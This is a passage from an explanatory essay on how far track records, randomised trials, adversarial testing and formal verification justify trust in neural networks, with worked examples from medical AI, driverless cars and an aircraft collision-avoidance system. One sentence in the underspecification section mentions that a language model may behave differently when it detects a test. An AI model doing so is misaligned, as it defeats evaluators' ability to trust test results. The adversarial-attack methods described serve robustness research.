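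Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this to medical AI. The evidence for a system's reliability includes comparisons of its results with known solutions and real data, and checks on whether those results depend on an arbitrary feature of the model. It also includes the past successes and failures of the methods used to build the system, and the judgement of experts.

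Durán and Jongsma define reliability by comparing it with luck. After one good set of results, a reliable system is more likely to produce another than an unreliable system that produced its first set by chance. This seems right, but a reliable network and a lucky one can have identical records, so a hospital can't tell from the record alone which it has bought. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) says reliability is a tendency to be right over a suitable range of cases, including cases that have not yet occurred, so it is more than a track record.

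Durán's example of an inadequate record comes from a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to recognise criminals from ID photographs. On about 1,850 photographs it scored 0.95, where guessing scores 0.5. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, it did no better than chance, which they took as evidence that the original result was not just overfitting. Durán still thinks nobody should believe the network's verdicts, because crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and no accepted body of knowledge connects crime with the curve of a person's mouth.

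That is a good reason for suspicion, but it is in tension with London's argument, since aspirin also worked before anyone could explain how. A simpler objection is that the photographs of criminals and non-criminals came from different sources, and the test used photographs from those same sources. Such a test cannot distinguish a sign of criminality from a difference in how people took or chose the photographs.

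Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot provide the missing justification. If one program explains another, users need a reason to believe the explaining program, then a reason to believe whatever supports it, and so on. Buijsman answers that this series of reasons can end. Engineers understand many explanation methods well, and the open question is whether the explanations match the network, which one can often check by changing the inputs and running the network again. The justification then rests on a test, which fits Durán and Jongsma's general view better than it fits their argument against explanation.

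A more practical difficulty is that the theory doesn't specify how much each kind of evidence should count. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, say that they never meant to give a complete list or a ranking. The theory therefore gives little guidance to a hospital whose experts distrust a network with excellent test scores. Grote and colleagues add that the theory relies on experts and established standards as evidence that networks are reliable, while networks are disrupting those standards in medicine and criminal justice. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, also objects that an artefact's internal features may be indispensable to its reliability, in which case outside evidence could not replace knowledge of them.

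### How long is long enough?

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that a track record alone can't justify relying on a deep network. The track record of deep learning in general helps little, partly because nobody has access to all the failed attempts. A particular network's record is more relevant, but Duede argues that scientists can't be sure it covers enough of the unusual events the network will encounter. In many fields, each kind of unusual event is rare, but there are so many kinds that a network will often encounter one.

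Statistics gives an exact answer to part of this worry. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

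p ≈ 3/n

If a network reads 300 scans without a mistake, its error rate could still be as high as 1%, because at any higher rate a record that clean would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Statisticians call this the rule of three, since the limit is roughly three divided by the number of scans. To bring the limit down to one error in a million, the network would have to read three million scans without a mistake.

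The rule also makes Duede's rare events less troubling. If there were 1,000 kinds of strange situation on the road, each occurring about once in a million miles, a million-mile test would miss about 370 of them. But a car that completed the test without failing would have coped with the other 630, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if those were the only kinds it could handle. It would not be remarkable if engineers had repaired the car after each failure and counted those miles in its record, so a failure-free record has to start after the last repair.

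The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble later use and that someone would notice a failure. It treats all failures as equal, so one of the few it allows could be catastrophic. The result is also unreliable if a developer chooses a system because of its clean record. If a developer tests 20 networks that each have a true failure rate of 3/n, there is a 64% chance that at least one will complete n trials without a failure by luck. For this reason, Grote and colleagues say that developers can use a test set only once.

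Even a correct failure rate is an average. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that a network may compare differently with doctors in the whole population, in one local community or among patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over the others. Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Setting a separate limit on the failure rate for each group requires much more data. For a group that makes up 1% of patients, a hospital would need about 100 times as many patients in total to get an equally tight limit.

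### Driverless miles

Kalra and Paddock, of RAND, applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the time, the US had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives an n of about 275 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover that distance without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Estimating a death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

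By the end of September 2025, the American company Waymo had driven about 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. According to its published comparison, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and about 80% fewer that caused any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. That distance is long enough to compare injury rates but too short to compare death rates, because deaths are much rarer. Even if there had been no deaths, the data could only have ruled out death rates above about 2.4 per 100 million miles, which is more than twice the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

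The injury figures are impressive, but they come from places where Waymo chose to operate, mostly city streets in areas with little snow. The comparison also depends on estimates of how many crashes human drivers fail to report. Waymo also kept changing its software, so the miles were driven by a series of systems. Hatherley notes that even minor updates can change a network's behaviour dramatically, and that adding training data sometimes makes a network less accurate.

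Strictly speaking, a system's record starts over with every update. Applying that rule in practice would penalise companies for fixing faults, and many updates probably leave most of a system's behaviour unchanged. But someone has to judge how much of the old record still applies, and they can't do that by counting miles.

A system with a low crash rate can also have a serious fault that has not yet hurt anyone. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software to correct this. People found the fault because they were watching for that offence, not because it showed up in injury statistics.

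### A trial of AI in breast screening

A randomised trial avoids some of these problems because it compares two groups in the same place at the same time. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women attending breast screening to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system rated each mammogram's risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read those with the highest risk. Ratti and Zuchowski cite interim results from 2023 for about 80,000 of the women. In these results, the two procedures found cancer at similar rates, but radiologists had much less work with AI.

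Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. They had followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. The two groups were almost the same size.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

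The AI procedure did not cause more false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval: 35% reduction to 18% increase). The trial's main purpose was to test whether AI would make interval cancers more than 20% more common, and the confidence interval rules that out. The trial therefore supports using AI to save radiologists' time but does not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

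The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% does not show how many more patients benefited. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would presumably have turned up at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Early detection can help patients in the first group but not the second, and two years of follow-up cannot show how many cancers belong to each.

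None of this required knowing how the AI reads a mammogram. Because the women were assigned to procedures at random, the groups should not have differed systematically in any other way. If the AI relied on a shortcut, the results already include the shortcut's effects on these women. This is much better evidence than accuracy on a test set, and it is the kind London had in mind.

The conclusion applies to one AI system, used with one type of mammography machine by Swedish radiologists. If the AI relied on a peculiarity of those machines, the trial would not have revealed it, and a hospital with different machines might get worse results. The trial also tested the AI and the radiologists together, so it doesn't show that the AI could do the job alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes treating the success of such teams as an indicator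 of reliability in computational reliabilism. The trial took years, during which a developer could have updated the system many times.

### Equal scores, different networks

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) identifies another reason good results in one setting may not carry over to another. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on test data but behave differently in use.

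For example, suppose a small network computes f(x1, x2) = |x1 − x2|. The simpler function g(x1, x2) = x1 − x2 gives the same output whenever x1 is at least as large as x2. If every training and test example meets that condition, f and g will get identical scores, however many examples there are. But for x1 = 3 and x2 = 5, f gives 2 and g gives −2.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in real networks. They trained copies of an image classifier on the same data, changing only the random starting point. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on photographs with added distortions, such as pixelation. Networks that detect eye disease in retinal photographs also differed in how well they performed on images from a type of camera missing from their training data.

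Duede takes underspecification to show that accuracy on held-out data cannot justify reliance, and thinks opacity makes the problem worse because scientists cannot inspect the networks and discard the bad ones. But scientists can also discard bad networks by testing them differently. A single example with x2 larger than x1 is enough to distinguish f from g, and D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests that suit the intended use. It is hard to know which inputs to try. Researchers got some ideas from saliency maps for the COVID-19 X-rays, and an expert who knows how hospitals differ might suggest others. Without such an idea, a developer could run a million more ordinary tests and learn nothing about how f and g differ. A language model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so even a well-chosen input may give a misleading result.

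### Searching for failures

In adversarial testing, people search for inputs that make a network fail instead of waiting for failures to turn up. For an image classifier, the search usually relies on the loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. One early attack, the fast gradient sign method, changes every value in the image x by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases L:

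x′ = x + ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

Stronger attacks take many smaller steps. They recompute the derivatives after each step and keep every value within ε of the original.

For example, suppose a program treats two measurements as different if |x1 − x2| is above 0.05, and as matching otherwise. For the inputs 0.50 and 0.52, the output is 0.02, so they match. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.02, random changes within this limit would reverse the decision about once in 32 tries. The derivatives immediately show that lowering x1 and raising x2 increases the output. Changing each by the full 0.02 gives 0.48 and 0.54, and the output rises to 0.06, which reverses the decision. Random guessing would also work quickly with only two inputs, but it would be almost hopeless for an image with thousands of pixels.

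A successful attack proves that a network has a weakness, but a failed one doesn't show that the network has none. As Goodfellow and Papernot explain in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, testing can show that at least a certain number of inputs cause failure, whereas security requires knowing that at most a certain number do. The rule of three doesn't help here, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random.

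Goodfellow and Papernot were too optimistic in 2017 when they still expected standard attack software to make such tests conclusive, so that doing well against a reference attack would prove a defence's strength. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven of them worked by making the derivatives useless to an attacker. Using attacks designed to get around this, the researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

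The program that compares measurements could pass a test this way if its designer added a defence that rounds the output to the nearest hundredth. The derivative would then be zero almost everywhere, so an attack that follows it would have no direction to move in. But the program would still err on the inputs 0.48 and 0.54, and an attacker could find them by computing the derivatives without the rounding step.

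Croce and Hein (2020) created AutoAttack to make such mistakes less likely. It combines four attacks that need no tuning, one of which doesn't use derivatives. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness*, they ran it on more than 50 published models. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than originally reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to compare defences. One of its main rankings uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and lets the attack change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An ordinary network that correctly classifies about 95% of the original photographs gets 0% right under attack. By 2024, the top-ranked network got about 75% right under attack and about 94% right on the original photographs.

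That is real progress, but small changes still turned the best network's answer from right to wrong on about 19% of the photographs, in a dataset that is easy by current standards. The ranking also covers only one kind of change, so it doesn't guarantee reliability against rotated images or stickers on road signs. And 75% is an upper limit, since an attack designed for that network might lower it. Guaranteeing a minimum requires certified robustness, which failed attacks can't establish, however many are tried.

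## What can be proved about a trained network, and how?

Formal verification can give guarantees that failed attacks cannot. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, give the general form of the problem. Someone specifies a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and asks whether

f(x) is in Y for every x in X

A verifier is a program that tries to answer this question. It may return a proof, a counterexample (an input in X whose output lies outside Y), or no answer.

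Researchers most often check local robustness. Here X contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most ε in each colour value, and Y contains every output that scores the correct category highest. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light that a network classified as green after a single-pixel change. A proof of local robustness would rule out this error, but each photograph needs its own proof.

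A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches a correct answer eventually. Soundness alone is easy, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A program that tests a thousand random inputs and reports the property as proved if none fails always gives an answer, but it is unsound.

### Why the problem is hard

Each neuron in a ReLU network either passes its total on unchanged or outputs zero. If we fix which of the two each neuron does, the whole network becomes a linear function, and standard software can check the property quickly. But a network with n such neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations, which for 300 neurons is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

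*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that a clever method cannot always avoid this difficulty, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. This means that it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. A counterexample is quick to check by running the network, but finding one can be hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle.

The puzzle in the proof is called 3-SAT. It consists of a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to make every clause true at once by choosing which of the letters are true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can compute whether "a or b or c" holds:

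y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

A clause's y value is 1 if at least one of its letters is true and 0 if none is. For "not c", the network uses 1 − c in place of c. The y values of n clauses add up to n only when every clause is true, so a verifier that could always determine quickly whether the sum can reach n would solve every such puzzle quickly.

The inputs must also be exactly 0 or 1, and a network's inputs can usually take any value in between. The expression a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive everywhere between them, so it is enough to require that it equal zero. (The expression that Katz and colleagues print for this step also lets through values such as 0.5, but the repair does not affect their conclusion.)

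Any complete verifier will be impractically slow on some networks, unless every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt. But this is a worst-case result, and ordinary networks aren't trained to encode logic puzzles, so experiments are needed to find out how hard they are to verify.

### Bounds and splits

The small network from earlier sections, f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), is easy to verify by hand. Suppose we want to prove that f ≤ 0.3 whenever both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6. This is true because the network computes the distance between its inputs, which are never more than 0.2 apart. A verifier has to prove the bound from the weights.

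The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates a lower and upper bound on each neuron's value, one layer at a time. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the first hidden neuron outputs a value between 0 and 0.2, as does the second. Their sum is therefore at most 0.4. This bound doesn't prove the property, because it is above 0.3, and it doesn't refute the property either, because no input produces 0.4. The bound is too high because the method treats the two neurons separately, although they can never both be positive.

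Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If x1 is at least as large as x2, the second neuron outputs zero and the first outputs at most 0.2, so f ≤ 0.2. If x2 is larger, the first neuron outputs zero and the second outputs at most 0.2, so again f ≤ 0.2. Every input falls into one of these cases, so the property holds. Splitting on every neuron in a large network would bring back the 2ⁿ combinations, so a practical verifier needs bounds tight enough to make most splits unnecessary.

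### Linear relaxation

A better bound keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Suppose a neuron's total z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Its output then lies between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through zero, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. For both hidden neurons in the small network, l is −0.2 and u is 0.2, so the upper line is z/2 + 0.1. Adding the two neurons gives

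f ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 0.1 + (x2 − x1)/2 + 0.1 = 0.2

The inputs cancel, and the property follows without splitting. In a deeper network, a verifier starts at the output and works backward, replacing each neuron with one of its bounding lines until only the inputs remain.

The lower bound depends on α. With slopes of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, the bound is f ≥ x1 − x2, which can be as low as −0.2. With equal slopes the inputs cancel again and f ≥ 0, which is the true minimum. A large network has thousands of these slopes, and a verifier can tune them using gradients, much as training tunes weights. Any slopes from 0 to 1 give a valid bound, so poor tuning can cause a verifier to miss a proof but not to accept a false one.

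Straight-line bounds on each neuron can be too loose to prove a true property, even with the best slopes. The function g(t) = ReLU(t) − ReLU(2t − 1), for t between −1 and 1, never exceeds 0.5. The best bound from straight lines is 0.75, because at t = 0.5 the upper line for the first neuron allows 0.75 while the second neuron may output zero. Proving that g ≤ 0.6 requires splitting the range at t = 0. Below zero, both neurons output zero. Above it, the first neuron outputs exactly t, and a lower line of slope ½ for the second gives g ≤ t − (2t − 1)/2 = 0.5.

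In branch and bound, the verifier computes a bound. If the bound is too loose, it picks a neuron, splits the problem into two cases and bounds each of them. It drops the cases it has proved and splits the others further. It stops when it finds a real counterexample, has no cases left or runs out of time.

α,β-CROWN, a verifier from a team led by researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, combines these ideas and runs many cases at once on graphics processors. The α in its name refers to the tunable slopes. The β refers to a way of using the information that each split provides. Consider the case where x1 ≥ x2 in the small network. A bound computed over the whole square of inputs still allows x2 − x1 to reach 0.2, although it cannot be positive in this case. Since x1 − x2 cannot be negative here, adding β × (x1 − x2) to an upper bound keeps it valid for any β of zero or more.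 With β = 1 the bound on x2 − x1 falls from 0.2 to 0, which is correct. The verifier tunes the β values along with the slopes.

Comparing α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple tries an attack, then linear relaxation with tuned slopes, and never splits. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for both in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121. On classifiers of small photographs in 100 categories, SuperSimple proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 127. On networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, SuperSimple proved 54 and α,β-CROWN proved 139.

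### Proving things about an aircraft system

Those aircraft networks are the best-known case. ACAS Xu is a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They trained 45 networks as a possible replacement, and together these take up less than three megabytes.

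Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the network recommends the option with the lowest score. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous recommendations and nine values of the time until the aircraft are no longer vertically separated.

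Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that this cannot rule out faults at inputs between those tested. They wrote ten properties and checked them with Reluplex, a verifier based on the simplex method for solving linear problems. During its search, Reluplex lets some neurons break the ReLU rule temporarily and then repairs them. It splits on a neuron only after repairing it several times. After splits on about a tenth of the neurons, the rest often had only one possible state.

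One property concerns an intruder that is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with both moving at 960 feet per second or more. In this situation, the network must not output "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property was meant to apply. This is a modest assurance because two aircraft at those speeds would close the gap in less than a second, and if they were at the same altitude, any advice would come too late. Reluplex also proved a similar property, about a slower intruder flying away, for the same 42 networks.

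Another property limits the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks, using about four and a half days of computing, and timed out on the other four. Of six further properties, each concerning a single network, Reluplex proved four, refuted one and timed out on one. One of the proved properties is that the network advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left.

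The refuted property was that the network, having previously advised a weak left turn, would either repeat that advice or answer "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation was large. The counterexample was a real fault, since the network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Testing in simulation had already revealed the same discrepancy before verification did.

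The tenth property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring option when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The counterexamples therefore revealed a mistake in the property rather than in the networks. That is useful, but someone who understood the system had to judge which of the two was wrong.

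Verifiers have since become much faster. The 2026 competition used the same ten properties but checked the first four on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three verifiers answered all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of the proofs. Some of the additional counterexamples may be harmless, since Katz and colleagues had excluded certain networks from three of those four properties.

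### The annual competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020, on hardware of equal cost. The organisers pose questions, grouped into benchmarks, about networks contributed by other researchers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 benchmarks in the regular track and nine in an extended track for benchmarks that fewer teams had voted to include. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Their tasks included predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts, managing power grids, recognising traffic signs and screening sentences sent to a medical chatbot.

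A verifier earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, got nothing for failing to answer, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing was worthwhile only with a better than 94% chance of being right. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark scored 100, regardless of how many questions the benchmark contained.

The following table shows the 2025 entrants and the 2026 runner-up, with the number of questions each answered in the regular track.

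| Verifier | Place in 2025 | Answered in 2025 (of 2,699) | Place in 2026 | Answered in 2026 (of 3,373) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,575 (95%) | 1 | 3,164 (94%) |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 2,437 (90%) | 4 | 2,637 (78%) |
| PyRAT | 3 | 2,092 (78%) | 3 | 2,679 (79%) |
| CORA | 4 | 1,872 (69%) | 6 | 1,776 (53%) |
| NNV | 5 | 1,101 (41%) | 5 | 1,991 (59%) |
| nnenum | 6 | 1,596 (59%) | 11 | 1,378 (41%) |
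| SobolBox | 7 | 1,439 (53%) | 12 | 559 (17%) |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2 | 3,108 (92%) |

The regular track grew to 24 benchmarks in 2026, several of them from the previous year's extended track, and not every verifier attempted them all, so the lower percentages that year do not mean that verifiers got worse. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, which suggests that the field may now move quickly. In the regular track, the organisers found no wrong answers from Vibecheck, one from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT.

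Those counts are minimums, because the organisers usually learn that a proof is wrong only when another verifier produces a counterexample. For example, SobolBox searches for violations by sampling and optimisation, and if it finds none, it may report the property as proved, which its developer calls unsound. In 2025 it reported 795 proofs on a benchmark of 1,080 questions about sentences, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 647 of the same questions. Hundreds of SobolBox's proofs must have been wrong. The organisers at first penalised only 21, and the number rose to 403 when they accepted counterexamples that fell short by a rounding error.

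The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 94% of the questions in 2026, but nearly a third of them came from that same sentence benchmark, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. It answered all of those and 91% of the rest. Its results ranged from 100% on many benchmarks to 62% on a set of vision transformers, which are image classifiers with an architecture similar to that of language models.

Those transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN answered all 18 questions about VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million. Size is therefore not the only thing that makes verification hard. Some of the VGGNet-16 questions allowed changes to just one pixel, which leaves most neurons in a fixed state, whereas the transformer questions allowed small changes to the whole image. The transformers also contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.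 The VGGNet-16 result therefore does not show that verifiers can handle every network of that size. VGGNet-16 is also small by current standards. Qwen3-32B, the language model whose neurons Cammarata studied, has more than 200 times as many parameters.

### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of network size by using only the network's outputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed the method's best-known form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. One makes many copies of an image, adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value in each copy, and has the network classify them all. The answer is the most common category.

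Suppose the most common category has a probability of at least pA, and every other category has a probability of at most pB. Then the answer stays the same for every image within a distance

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two terms in brackets are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R is about 0.64.

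The formula comes from working out how much an attacker could change the probabilities by moving the image a distance δ. The noisy copies move with the image, but their old and new distributions overlap, which limits the change. In the worst case, the boundary between the categories is flat and the attacker moves straight towards it. The leading category's probability then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − δ/σ), and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + δ/σ). These become equal when δ = R. In the example, both reach 0.5 at a distance of 0.64.

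Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, which run from 0 to 1. A photograph in CIFAR-10, the image set described in the previous section, has 3,072 of these values. Within a distance of 0.64, an attacker can change all of them by about 3 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or just one by about 163. A guarantee based on this distance is therefore not directly comparable with one that limits the change to each value separately.

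The formula is a theorem, but the guarantee for any particular image is statistical, because nobody can calculate pA for a large network and researchers have to estimate it from noisy copies of the image. If 1,000 copies all receive the same category, the rule of three gives pA ≥ 0.997 with 95% confidence, and hence a distance of about 1.37. This leaves a chance of up to 5% that pA is lower and the guarantee is false. Researchers usually demand much higher confidence, but no number of copies reduces the chance to zero. Even 10,000 copies with identical answers would extend the distance only to about 1.7.

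This is still a much safer use of statistics than counting the miles driven by driverless cars. A program draws the noise, so the trials are independent and come from exactly the right distribution.

The method has two drawbacks. The guarantee applies to the majority vote and not to the original network, so every answer requires running the network many times. The network must also classify noisy images well. More noise allows a larger guaranteed distance but hides more of the detail that distinguishes categories.

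### What certified robustness costs

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which it is proved that no change up to a stated size alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues give ordinary and certified accuracy for six networks that Konstantin Kaulen contributed to the 2026 competition and described as state of the art. Tiny ImageNet, the second image set in the table, is harder than CIFAR-10 because it has 200 categories. The stated size is the most that each colour value may change, on a scale from 0 to 255.

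| Images and permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, up to 2 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, up to 2 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, up to 8 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, up to 8 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, up to 1 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
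| Tiny ImageNet, up to 1 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

On CIFAR-10, a network certified against changes of up to 8 out of 255 in each pixel value misclassifies about 43% of unaltered photographs, compared with about 5% for an ordinary network. For just over a third of the photographs, there is a proof that no such change can make the network misclassify them. Few users would accept this loss of accuracy for that guarantee unless they expected constant attacks.

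Certified networks also compare unfavourably with networks that have only survived attacks. For the same permitted change of 8, the top network on the RobustBench leaderboard got about 94% right on the original photographs and about 75% under attack. A better attack would have to reverse more than half of the answers that were still correct under attack to bring it down to the level of the certified networks. A developer who wants the most robust network in practice would probably choose an uncertified one.

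Much of the loss in accuracy comes from making a network easy to verify. Kaulen's training method penalises both errors on attacked images and the worst errors that interval bounds allow. This pushes the network towards functions for which those crude bounds are fairly accurate, but these are apparently not the best functions for recognising photographs. Other researchers build networks whose structure guarantees a bound.

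Certified accuracy is sometimes low partly because the verifier runs out of computing time. For changes of up to 2 on CIFAR-10, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but α,β-CROWN could not decide 14.3% of its cases. The wide network's true figure could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, and the standard network's from 66.0% to 72.6%, so the wide network may be more robust. Faster verifiers could raise the certified figures without retraining the networks. For changes of up to 8 they could add little, since nearly all of those cases are already decided.

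Randomised smoothing works on larger images. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy for a distance of 0.5 on ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a second network to remove the noise before classifying the image. These results are far better, and the task is far harder. However, the guarantee is statistical, and an attacker who spreads a distance of 0.5 evenly over a full-sized ImageNet photograph can change each colour value by less than 1 on the scale of 0 to 255.

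Katz and colleagues checked the aircraft networks without retraining them to make the proofs easier. With 300 neurons and five inputs each, the networks are small enough for a verifier to examine large regions of possible encounters, whereas each image proof covers only tiny changes to one photograph.

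## What does a proof about a network leave out?

A verifier tries to prove that a mathematical function f maps every input in a set X to an output in an acceptable set Y. Even if the proof is correct, it may not tell a pedestrian whether a self-driving car will notice them, because X and Y may poorly represent what people care about and the car's computer may not compute exactly f. The verifier may also contain a bug, and many networks are too large for the proofs people most want.

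### No formula for a pedestrian

"The car recognises every pedestrian" would be an excellent specification, but nobody can define in terms of pixel values which images contain a pedestrian. An engineer who had such a definition could use it as the detector and wouldn't need the network.

Researchers therefore prove substitute properties. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark based on a much reduced version of YOLO, a network that draws boxes around the objects in an image. The property to be proved is that at least one box still identifies the same object after any sufficiently small change to a given image. This property can hold for one photograph even if the network misses a pedestrian in another.

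Goodfellow and Papernot raised two objections to such substitutes in 2017. Nobody can list in advance all the natural images near which a network's answer should stay the same. The neighbourhoods around those images are also somewhat arbitrary. Researchers keep them small because people agree that such small changes don't alter what a picture shows, but the full set of images showing the same thing is larger and has an irregular shape that nobody knows how to specify.

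A classifier with a single input illustrates both problems. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) trained one on the inputs 0, 0.3 and 0.4, which belong to category 0, and 0.7 and 1, which belong to category 1. It outputs 1 whenever the input is at least about 0.695, so it classifies all five examples correctly. Suppose the true boundary is 0.5. The classifier is then wrong about every input from 0.5 up to 0.695, nearly a fifth of the range from 0 to 1. Yet one can prove that changing any of the five inputs by up to 0.005 leaves the answer correct, since even 0.7 is slightly farther than that from 0.695. The five proofs together cover only 4% of the range.

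A larger neighbourhood would not fix this. Stability within 0.2 of the input 0.4 would require the answer 0 at 0.6, where the right answer is 1. A verifier could then prove the property only for a classifier that makes a mistake.

For images, the proofs cover far less. A second photograph of the same pedestrian, taken a moment later, will usually differ from the first by more than 8 out of 255 in many colour values, so a proof about the first doesn't apply to it. Relying on a shortcut can also make a network's stability easier to prove. Some of the COVID-19 classifiers that DeGrave and colleagues studied responded to the markers on X-rays. A change of a few brightness levels cannot erase a marker such as a bold white letter, so a network that relied on such markers might be provably robust on every test image and still fail at another hospital.

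### Local and global properties

Robustness near one known image is a local property. A global property, which covers every input the network could receive, would be much more useful. For example, it might require that no two inputs within a distance ε of each other get different answers.

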